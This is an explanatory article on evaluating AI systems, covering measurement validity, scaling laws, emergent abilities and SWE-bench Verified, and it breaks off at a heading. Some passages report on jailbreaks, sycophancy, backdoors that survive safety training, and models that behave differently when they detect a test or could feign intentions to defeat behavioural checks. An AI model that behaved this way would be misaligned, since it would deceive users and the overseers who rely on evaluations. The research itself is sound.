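# Evaluations as a scientific instrument for studying AI systems

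## What makes a test of an AI system a scientific measurement

An evaluation of an AI system, or "eval", is a structured test in which someone runs the system on a set of tasks in a stated way and scores the results by a rule. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare many systems. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, trace benchmarking to the 1980s. The central idea of benchmarking is to hold the test constant, so that any difference in scores must come from the systems. Most systems tested today are large language models, which are programs that learned from enormous amounts of text. They answer questions and write code, and they can carry out long jobs on a computer when a developer gives them tools.

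Most of what we know about how AI models behave comes from testing them, because there is little theory to predict their behavior. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts AI with physics and chemistry, where reliable technology usually grew out of understanding. In AI the technology came first, through large-scale experiment and the pursuit of benchmark scores. Companies now use those scores to decide on releases, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models show "high impact capabilities" under technical evaluation. It therefore matters whether a score is a measurement in the same sense that a temperature is.

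### From a prompt to a score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model does arithmetic with clock times. The evaluator writes 50 questions, called tasks, such as "A train leaves at 09:50 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" The evaluator also needs a harness, the software around the model during the test. The harness puts each question into a prompt, adds an instruction to reply in the form HH:MM, and controls whether the model gets a calculator, how many attempts it has and how much text it may produce before answering.

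The model replies "12:25 pm". A scorer, here a few lines of code, compares this with the answer key, "12:25". If the scorer requires an exact match, the correct answer is marked wrong. If it accepts any reply that contains the key, the model passes, but so would a reply listing six possible times, including 12:25.

Suppose the model passes 41 of the 50 questions, and the evaluator reports a statistic, 82%. With only 50 questions, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 71% to 93%, so a rival that scores 88% is not clearly better. The evaluator then adds a line to the prompt telling the model to work through the sum before answering, and the score rises to 46 out of 50, even though the model itself has not changed. Adding this line is an example of elicitation, the effort to bring out what a system can do through prompts, tools, further training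 or computing power.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes the arithmetic down in general form. Call the system π and a single task instance μ. The response R(π, μ) is the score on that instance, and it can vary from run to run because a model may answer the same question differently twice. Its expected value, ψ(π, μ), is the system's performance on the instance. The usual headline number is the average of the estimated ψ over N instances:

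score = (1/N) × [ψ(π, μ₁) + ψ(π, μ₂) + … + ψ(π, μ_N)]

The formula shows two weak points. A single run per question gives a poor estimate of ψ, and the average depends on which instances the evaluator picked. If half the train journeys were replaced with ones that cross midnight, the 82% would change even though the model stayed the same.

Before any averaging, the results of a test form a table with one row for each system, one column for each task, and the result in each cell. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), calls this table the response matrix. On a quiz, the system in each row is a model, but on tasks that take many steps with tools, it is a model plus its harness, and the score depends partly on the harness. This is why a 2025 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, reserved the word "evaluation"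 for the whole process, including test conditions and reporting.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best, while a propensity is what it tends to do by default in a given kind of situation. *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. Its propensity was to refuse harmful or discriminatory requests, which it usually did politely. But it was capable of writing such text, as users showed by "jailbreaking" it, meaning they found prompts that got around its training.

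Models can also have dangerous propensities without the matching capabilities. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al., 2026) found that models under pressure frequently chose high-risk tools even though they lacked the ability to carry out such actions unaided. Evaluators who tested only capability would have judged those models harmless. Burden argues that because most adults are capable of serious damage but very few do it, evaluators should look for the circumstances and incentives that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour, as well as checking for "dangerous capabilities".

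Passing a capability test is stronger evidence than failing one, which matters for safety. If a model solves a task without guessing or having seen the answer in its training data, it has the capability. If it fails, it may lack the capability, or the prompt may have been clumsy, the harness may have lacked a tool, or the budget may have run out. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and the true level may be much higher. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) cites a study in which subtle changes in prompt formatting moved the accuracy of several widely used open models by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites Anthropic's report of shifts of about 5 points from changes as small as labelling the options (1) instead of (A).

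Apollo also pointed to the contest for the top score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Google's Gemini Ultra took the record in late 2023 with a new way of sampling and combining answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 was still ahead under an older method, which takes the majority vote of 32 worked answers. Days later, Microsoft published a new prompting technique for GPT-4 and narrowly retook the record.

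One reader of the post objected that a moderate amount of extra training on similar questions would remove most of this sensitivity. That is probably right for multiple-choice tests, though outside evaluators can often only prompt the model. But extra training only raises the lower bound on what the model can do, and a company needs an upper bound to show that a model cannot help build a weapon.

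### Five requirements

Psychologists have spent over a century working out when a test score means something, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale that reads 70, 74 and 68 kilograms within a minute is unreliable. One that always reads 5 kilograms too heavy is reliable but still wrong, so reliability is necessary but not enough. For language models, *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) says results should stay stable across repeated runs, paraphrased prompts, random seeds, tool configurations and time. The scoring must be reliable too, since two scorers may disagree about the same answer, as two teachers may mark one essay differently. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats agreement between raters as a basic requirement for evaluating agents. The problem is worse when the scorer is itself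 a language model.

Comparability is the degree to which results from different systems, tests or laboratories fit on one scale. Temperature readings of 38°C and 100.4°F are comparable because a formula converts one to the other, but in AI such a formula is often missing. Truong and Koyejo give the example of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that grew over time. Its results table covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells are filled, because older models took the test when it had 713 or 880 problems. Simple averages therefore compare models tested on different sets of problems. The missing results are also not random, since the models with complete results are newer and generally stronger.

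Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Burden imagines giving a well-validated human intelligence test to a dog. The dog would score zero, mostly because it cannot read, but nobody would conclude that dogs have no intelligence. With machines, the mistake tends to be overestimating their ability. Raven's matrices, a puzzle in which the test-taker completes a grid of symbols, track a general reasoning ability in people. In the 1990s, computer programs were beating most people at them without being good at much else. Burden also describes a test in which models judge whether film reviews are positive. A system could do well by recognising the film and looking up its average rating, without understanding sentiment.

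*Measurement Without Validity* gives the standard checks for catching this. The tasks should cover the whole property, not just the part that is easy to test. Scores should rise and fall with other measures of the same property, but not with measures of unrelated properties. If the clock-arithmetic score tracked a model's tendency to write HH:MM, it would partly measure whether the model follows the format. A test can also become less valid once people compete on it. The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes how the organisers of a public safety challenge revised their metric for the next year's contest and looked for exploits before participants could use them to raise scores without building anything safer. It concludes that every evaluation setting should be treated as adversarial.

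A university uses an admissions test to predict which applicants will do well in their degrees. A test has predictive validity to the degree that its scores forecast behaviour outside the test, on new tasks, in real use, or in new models. Forecasts about new models rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. Psychometricians often treat predictive validity as one kind of evidence for construct validity, but the distinction matters here because a test can forecast well while nobody knows what it measures. Burden treats prediction as central to evaluation, because calling a system fit for purpose means predicting how it will perform later. Nguyen is sceptical about the field's progress and finds that most regularities in deep learning hold only in settings close to the one where researchers found them.

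The last requirement is non-reactivity, which means that a system behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. Drivers brake for a speed camera and speed up after it, so the camera's record is a poor guide to how they drive. Researchers who study people call this the Hawthorne effect. Physicists can mostly ignore it because the objects they study don't react to being tested. Burden describes the machine version as the "absent supervisor" problem, in which a system that can detect whether it is supervised can learn to act differently when it is not. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, makes this a practical problem. It also threatens the other four requirements, because a model that changes its behavior for a test can give perfectly repeatable results that are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

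### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Psychometrics also offers a piece of mathematics for the comparability problem, the item response model. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has one number for ability, each task has one number for difficulty, and

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The chance rises to 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, 88% by two units, and 95% by three. It falls to 27% when ability is one unit below difficulty. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

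Suppose model A, with ability 1, takes a test whose tasks all have difficulty 0, and scores 73%. Model B, with ability 2, takes a test whose tasks all have difficulty 2, and scores 50%. A's score is higher only because its test is easier. B would score 88% on A's test, and A would score 27% on B's.

Nobody observes abilities or difficulties directly, so a statistician estimates them from the response matrix by finding the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. If A and B share no tasks, and no third system links their tests, the statistician cannot tell a strong model on a hard test from a weak model on an easy one. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention, like setting 0°C at the freezing point of water.

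This approach relies on a strong assumption, that all test-takers find the same tasks hard. Burden notes that this can fail even for people, who may find it easier to name the capitals of countries near their own. The assumption fits AI systems even less well. Nguyen describes models that solve research-level mathematics and yet have asserted that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which no one would expect from a single ordering of difficulty. Designers of tests for people also estimate difficulty from large, fairly stable populations. There are few leading AI models at any moment and developers keep replacing them, so the difficulty estimates may be out of date before they are much use.

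### The dispute over a science of evals

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published its call on 22 January 2024, partly for legal reasons. AI companies had begun to tie safety measures to test results through voluntary "responsible scaling policies", and laws might follow. Apollo expected that a company facing large financial losses from a failed test would challenge the result in court, and it did not think the tests of the day would hold up. Its model was aviation, where early pioneers mostly tried to get planes to fly reliably, informal standards developed between about 1920 and 1950, and regulators who relied on statistics came after about 1960. In a similarly mature field of AI testing, testers could state that the chance of a bad outcome under normal use is below 1 in 10,000.

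Some readers doubted the aviation analogy. An airline wants a guaranteed minimum, that a plane will safely fly at least so many thousand miles, while evaluators of dangerous capabilities want a guaranteed maximum, that the model won't do the harmful thing in any set-up. A maximum is far harder to establish. Planes are also safe because operators keep them within the conditions that engineers tested. Apollo's side answered that people will be reassured by "we ran all the evals and found nothing" whatever the caveats, so the field should address the problem. They are right about how people will react, but that doesn't make a maximum easier to establish.

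Another reader found it clarifying to replace "eval" with "experiment" throughout the post. The distinction matters because an experiment has a hypothesis that the result could count against, which a leaderboard generally lacks. Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers on AI evaluation and classed 57% as benchmarking. Another 14% start from a hypothesis about a system's behaviour and design tasks to isolate that behaviour. One of these tested whether a model that has learned "A is B" also learns "B is A", and found that it does not. Only 12% of the papers tried to model an underlying ability. These proportions are rough because the sample leaned towards recent and varied work, and Burden and colleagues warn that it may over-represent benchmarking.

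Researchers from the older tradition complained that Apollo had overlooked the field's history. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauded the initiative but had comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Burden made the case at greater length that July. Researchers had already applied item response models to image classifiers and speech recognition, and had proposed broad batteries such as the Cognitive Decathlon in the 2000s. "Evals" at AI companies and safety organisations looked narrow by comparison, because they consisted of finding a fault, training it away and testing again, with no way of telling what a clean result meant. Apollo's post did credit benchmark builders and fairness researchers, though it drew its standards more from aviation and physics than from psychology. But Burden concedes that the abilities named in the early batteries did not predict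 performance, and that methods built for humans often fail on machines. In 2024 there was still little evidence that the older tradition's tools worked on language models.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from the evaluation of drugs, cars and food. Measures improve through repetition. Early thermometers disagreed, which helped their makers learn which liquids were reliable, and physicists then learned about temperature itself through calibration. Institutions also matter, and they cost money. Running HELM, a broad Stanford benchmark, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of specialised computing. The most important lesson is that testing before release is never enough. A database of reports from patients already vaccinated helped doctors learn that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation,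 chiefly in young males. Fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations by the end of 2023 took account of how people interact with the system, so there is much that similar reports about AI systems could reveal.

Burden argues for studying the inside of the model, because a sufficiently advanced system could defeat any purely behavioural test by pretending to have different intentions. Researchers can store the system's network on a disk, then inspect and alter it, which they cannot do with a human brain. Weidinger and colleagues, by contrast, recommend a behavioural approach that treats the system as a black box, so the critics of testing disagree about whether to look inside. Together, their arguments still make a serious case against making evaluations *the* main instrument. On this view, deployment records and the study of internals should count as much as test scores, because each can expose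 errors that the tests cannot.

The *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* predicts that model releases, demonstrations and near-disasters will drive action far better than eval scores, and that evals will vary in quality as widely as other research. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies that recommend good practice and found that they focus much more on reporting than on how to run a test. Better reporting would make results easier to compare, but it would not fix a test that is invalid.

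Giving tests, deployment records and reverse-engineering equal weight is hard in practice. Deployment records exist only after release, when the harm they document has already happened. Reverse-engineering a network is slow, and as Burden points out, someone who has recovered the algorithm inside a model must still find out which problems it can solve. Evidence about an unreleased model therefore comes mostly from tests.

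## Predicting test scores from training compute

A developer can estimate how a model will perform before building it by training a series of small models, measuring each one, fitting a curve to the results and extending the curve to the planned size. When this kind of curve, called a scaling law, works, it is the clearest case of predictive validity in AI testing. Scaling laws work best for predicting a number called the loss, which matters little to most people outside the field.

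### Scaling laws for loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text that the model did not train on. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is roughly six times the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) times the number of training tokens.

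Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute, assuming it is used efficiently, and C₀ is a fitted constant. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the shape of the network made little difference. The formula implies that the loss can fall to zero, which is impossible because no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve would have to flatten somewhere. Later formulas add a constant for the loss that no model can remove and use the power law to describe the rest, called the reducible loss.

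With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Suppose the irreducible part is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.7. Ten times the compute brings the loss to 2.59, and a thousand times brings it to 2.41. Halving the reducible part takes about a million times the compute. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a company can take them into account when deciding whether to pay for a training run.

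The law also seemed to tell developers how to divide their compute between a bigger network and more text, and here it misled them. Kaplan's team advised that ten times the compute should go into a model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the two factors separately:

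L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. Hoffmann et al. concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

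Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error partly to a training setting. The earlier experiments had used the same schedule for how fast the network adjusts its parameters for every amount of data, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to. Many of the earlier models were also very small. The flaw ran through all the experiments, so it skewed the forecasts even though the curves were smooth over many orders of magnitude. Other teams have since replicated the equal-growth rule, although *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication attempt, notes evidence that the best ratio depends on the quality of the data.

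### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI gave the best-known public demonstration with GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted curves to models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on the company's internal code without looking at partial results, and the forecast was very accurate.

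It also tried to forecast something closer to a useful skill, the pass rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. The formula was again a power law, this time for the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

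Registering the forecast in advance makes this much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But omitting the hardest problems matters, because someone worried about a dangerous ability cares most about the problems that small models never solve. The method needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally, since a pass rate near zero is very difficult to estimate and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Outsiders also cannot repeat the exercise, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute.

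The report also showed a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did well. OpenAI conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

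### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022), published a year before GPT-4, collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance through several model sizes and then rose sharply. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models could barely do three-digit addition below 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. On the exam benchmark MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

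Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later passed without a major change in architecture. A model's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence about what larger models of the same kind will be able to do.

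In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the scorer accepts only an exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
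|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column improves steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, but their experiments behaved much as the formula predicts. On arithmetic, the GPT-3 family improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches. When they kept exact matching but added many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also reviewed the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and right-or-wrong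 multiple choice. They also produced "emergence" in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

This result settles less than the paper's title suggests. Wei's team had already seen that loss improves in small models while accuracy stays flat, but thought this only a partial explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no long answer to match. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU with two continuous measures and still found a turning point once training loss fell below a certain level. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the replacement metric, a count of wrong tokens, barely separates easy questions from hard ones and poorly tracks the exact-match score that people usually want. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small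 Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt shifts in continuous statistics, but these occur in small models within a single training run, which is different from a jump between model sizes.

Predicting a smooth quantity, such as per-token accuracy, helps somewhat in predicting a sharp one, such as an exact-match score. Suppose small models suggest that a larger one will get 90% of tokens right, give or take 3 points. Even this good forecast implies a success rate anywhere from 25% to 48% on ten-token answers. On a job of 100 steps with no room for error, raising reliability per step from 98% to 99% raises the success rate from 13% to 37%. A sudden jump in the score may be an artefact of the scoring rule, but a user whose program fails because of one wrong character still experiences it as a jump. Exact match can therefore be the right measure even though it is hard to extrapolate.

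### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss

Multiple-choice scores have been hard to forecast, though they ought to be easier than scores on long answers, which depend on multiplying the probabilities of many tokens. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) explains why by following the calculation from loss to score in five model families and twelve benchmarks.

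Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives each wrong option 0.2, but wrongly if it gives one of them 0.5, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how probability moves among the wrong answers as models grow, which the scaling law for loss does not predict.

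Converting log-probabilities into test scores greatly weakens their correlation with training compute. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a school science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities to the available options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and converting them to right-or-wrong scores lowered the correlations further. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because shifting probability towards a likely wrong answer can change the result, while an equal shift towards an unlikely one does not. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had smoothed away jumps in the 2023 work, did not recover the lost information either. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option, but for a given probability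 on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. They also tested only small models, with at most 13 billion parameters.

### Forecasting from models that already exist

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models just to fit a curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses public models instead. This is difficult because developers use different data and methods, so different model families get very different results from the same compute.

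"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" adds an intermediate step between compute and score. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models, to the standard benchmark results of 77 models from 21 families. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Each combination serves as a scale, and within a family, a model's position on it rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The slope and starting point of that line differ between families, but the same S-shaped curve relates the scales to performance on a harder task in every family.

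Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tests, which require acting over many steps, with a method fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. Some abilities that others had called emergent also followed a smooth curve, which could be fitted using only models below 7 billion parameters. But OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute, so the prediction started from GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks. Predicting one test from others is useful when that test is expensive, but the model must already exist. It is also uncertain what the abilities extracted from benchmark scores represent, since *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that they are often proxies for model size.

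*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates what score a developer can reach with a given amount of training compute, after the usual further training. It uses about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new evaluations of models from 2022 to 2026, on six benchmarks. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile, the score that only about 2% of models with that compute exceed, because the average would mix good training recipes with bad ones and the highest score might be a fluke. The technique, quantile regression, penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the upper edge of the data.

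They then fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it on the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose test, because only 2% of models were meant to be above the curve, so an error of 2 points could mean that none were or that twice the intended number were. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. Most periods were only three months long, and the check covered only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached. A stronger result is that nearly all the best scores among extra models released up to March 2026 still fell under curves fitted to an old leaderboard.

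Competition mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The main fit put attainable accuracy on MATH at 54% for that much compute, an estimate that looks badly out of date. Zhang and colleagues treat such misses as a signal that training methods have improved and the curve needs refitting. This is sensible for monitoring, but a planner who relied on the old curve would have greatly underestimated MATH scores.

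*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) uses the item response model. In the paper's data, a model's estimated ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Suppose ten times the compute adds one unit of ability. On a question whose difficulty matched the old model's ability, the chance of success rises from 50% to 73%. On a question three units harder, it rises from 5% to 12%. A steady rise in ability therefore looks like rapid progress on a benchmark near the model's level and very little progress on a much harder one.

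The item response model also needs only about 1,100 values to describe 100 models on 1,000 questions, compared with 100,000 if each pair of model and question has its own value. Truong and colleagues tested it on 6,612 models and training checkpoints with 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct choice, which carries more information than marking it right or wrong. After they calibrated the questions on existing results, 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark gave forecasts about as good as, or better than, those from the usual method. In Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026), Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author, expects universities to benefit most because they are short of money.

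This method reduces the amount of testing needed, but someone still has to train the models. The transfer from one benchmark to another also works only if both measure the same thing, which the formula assumes but cannot establish. Compute is also no longer used only for training, since a model can attempt a problem many times. A model that solves a problem on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The Stanford team applied the same statistical model to repeated attempts, but used only 12 AI models and 120 questions, and they call that evidence preliminary.

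### How safety-relevant behaviour changes with scale

These forecasts all concern what models can do. Researchers often disagree about whether models' behavioral tendencies even strengthen or weaken with scale. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects the published trends, most of which rest on two to five model sizes within one family. Larger models were more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they want to hear, and planted backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models. But larger models were also better calibrated, with confidence that more closely matched their accuracy. Resistance to jailbreaks improved with size in some studies and showed no relation to it in others. In one family of image-reading models, sycophancy rose from 72% to 95% between 7 and 72 billion parameters, while reliance on shortcuts in the language fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

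Results for agents disagree in the same way. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put models under pressure to hit a performance target and compared larger and smaller members of two families. The larger model was less safe in one family but safer in the other, where it identified the ethical or legal problem and refused to continue. The proposed explanation is that greater capability strengthens whichever already dominates the model's plan, the target or the constraint. This fits both results, but using it to predict a third family's behaviour would require measuring beforehand which of the two dominates.

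Canale tried to replace such comparisons with a measured law. For each kind of failure, the "burden" is the effort a given training method needs to bring the failure rate below a fixed target, and it grows with model size N as

B(N) = a × N^α

If α is below 1, the safety effort required grows more slowly than the model, and if α is above 1, that effort takes a growing share of a budget that rises in proportion to model size. In a preregistered pilot on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky dispositions that the model stated. An exponent of 0.48 means about 11 times the effort over that 144-fold range. For sycophancy, the estimate was 0.89, or about 83 times the effort, but it was too uncertain to classify. A planted backdoor disappeared after 128 to 256 training examples if the trainer knew the trigger. If the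 trainer didn't know it, the backdoor remained after safety training at four of the five model sizes.

Canale also proves that fits on small models can be too optimistic. Suppose the burden has two parts, 100 × n^0.5 for common failures and n^1.5 for rare ones, where n is size relative to the smallest model. At n = 1 the common failures dominate and the measured exponent is about 0.5. At n = 100 the two parts are equal and the exponent is 1. At n = 10,000 it is almost 1.5. A researcher with only small models would wrongly conclude that the burden grows more slowly than model size even for large models. The exponents for false answers and stated dispositions rose towards 1 at the larger Qwen sizes. Canale's study is a single-author pilot that used a light form of training and two-option questions, and Canale makes no claim about the leading models. Nobody has yet forecast a safety-relevant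 behaviour in a much larger model the way OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss.

### Can anyone falsify the scaling hypothesis?

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law of compute, and a flattening curve would refute it. They consider it uninteresting on its own, because people care about loss only if it is connected to ability. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that no result could refute it, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

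They are right about that version, as the Word in Context test shows. After GPT-3 failed it, a believer in scale could have predicted that a larger model would pass. That prediction would have been correct, but the believer could have made it again after any number of further failures.

Researchers can make much more exact claims, however, and several have failed. Chinchilla refuted the earlier advice on dividing compute between model size and training data. GPT-4 missed its registered forecast on the easiest programming problems, and newer models exceeded the predicted ceiling in mathematics. Each forecast named a measurement and a value or limit for it, so the results could count against it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin have shown that the popular form of the hypothesis is too vague. They propose naming the expected abilities before training, which OpenAI had partly done the year before.

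They also doubt that researchers know enough about machine cognition to say which ability a score reflects, and this objection is harder to answer. A company could predict its next model's HumanEval score exactly and still not know whether the model will be good at maintaining real software.

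## SWE-bench Verified: what happens to a benchmark under heavy use

Much of software maintenance is resolving issues, which are written reports of bugs or requests for changes. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether AI systems can resolve issues from real projects. A human-checked version, SWE-bench Verified, followed in August 2024 and soon became the standard measure of AI coding. OpenAI, which had helped make it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and asked other developers to stop too.

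### How a bug report becomes a task

The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task uses an issue that a programmer has already fixed. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

The harness then runs two sets of unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks that the patch solves the problem. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so it checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch must pass every test in both sets, and the model is not shown any of them.

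This makes scoring automatic, but programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to add a warning that the setting was obsolete, and the hidden test passes only if the warning's wording matches theirs exactly. They had agreed on it in a discussion that the model cannot read.

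OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any one of them found a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified.

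GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new benchmark's tasks were somewhat easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the screening had removed impossible tasks. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

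Scores then climbed quickly. The best score reached 74.9% in the second half of 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026).

### Error bars on 500 tasks

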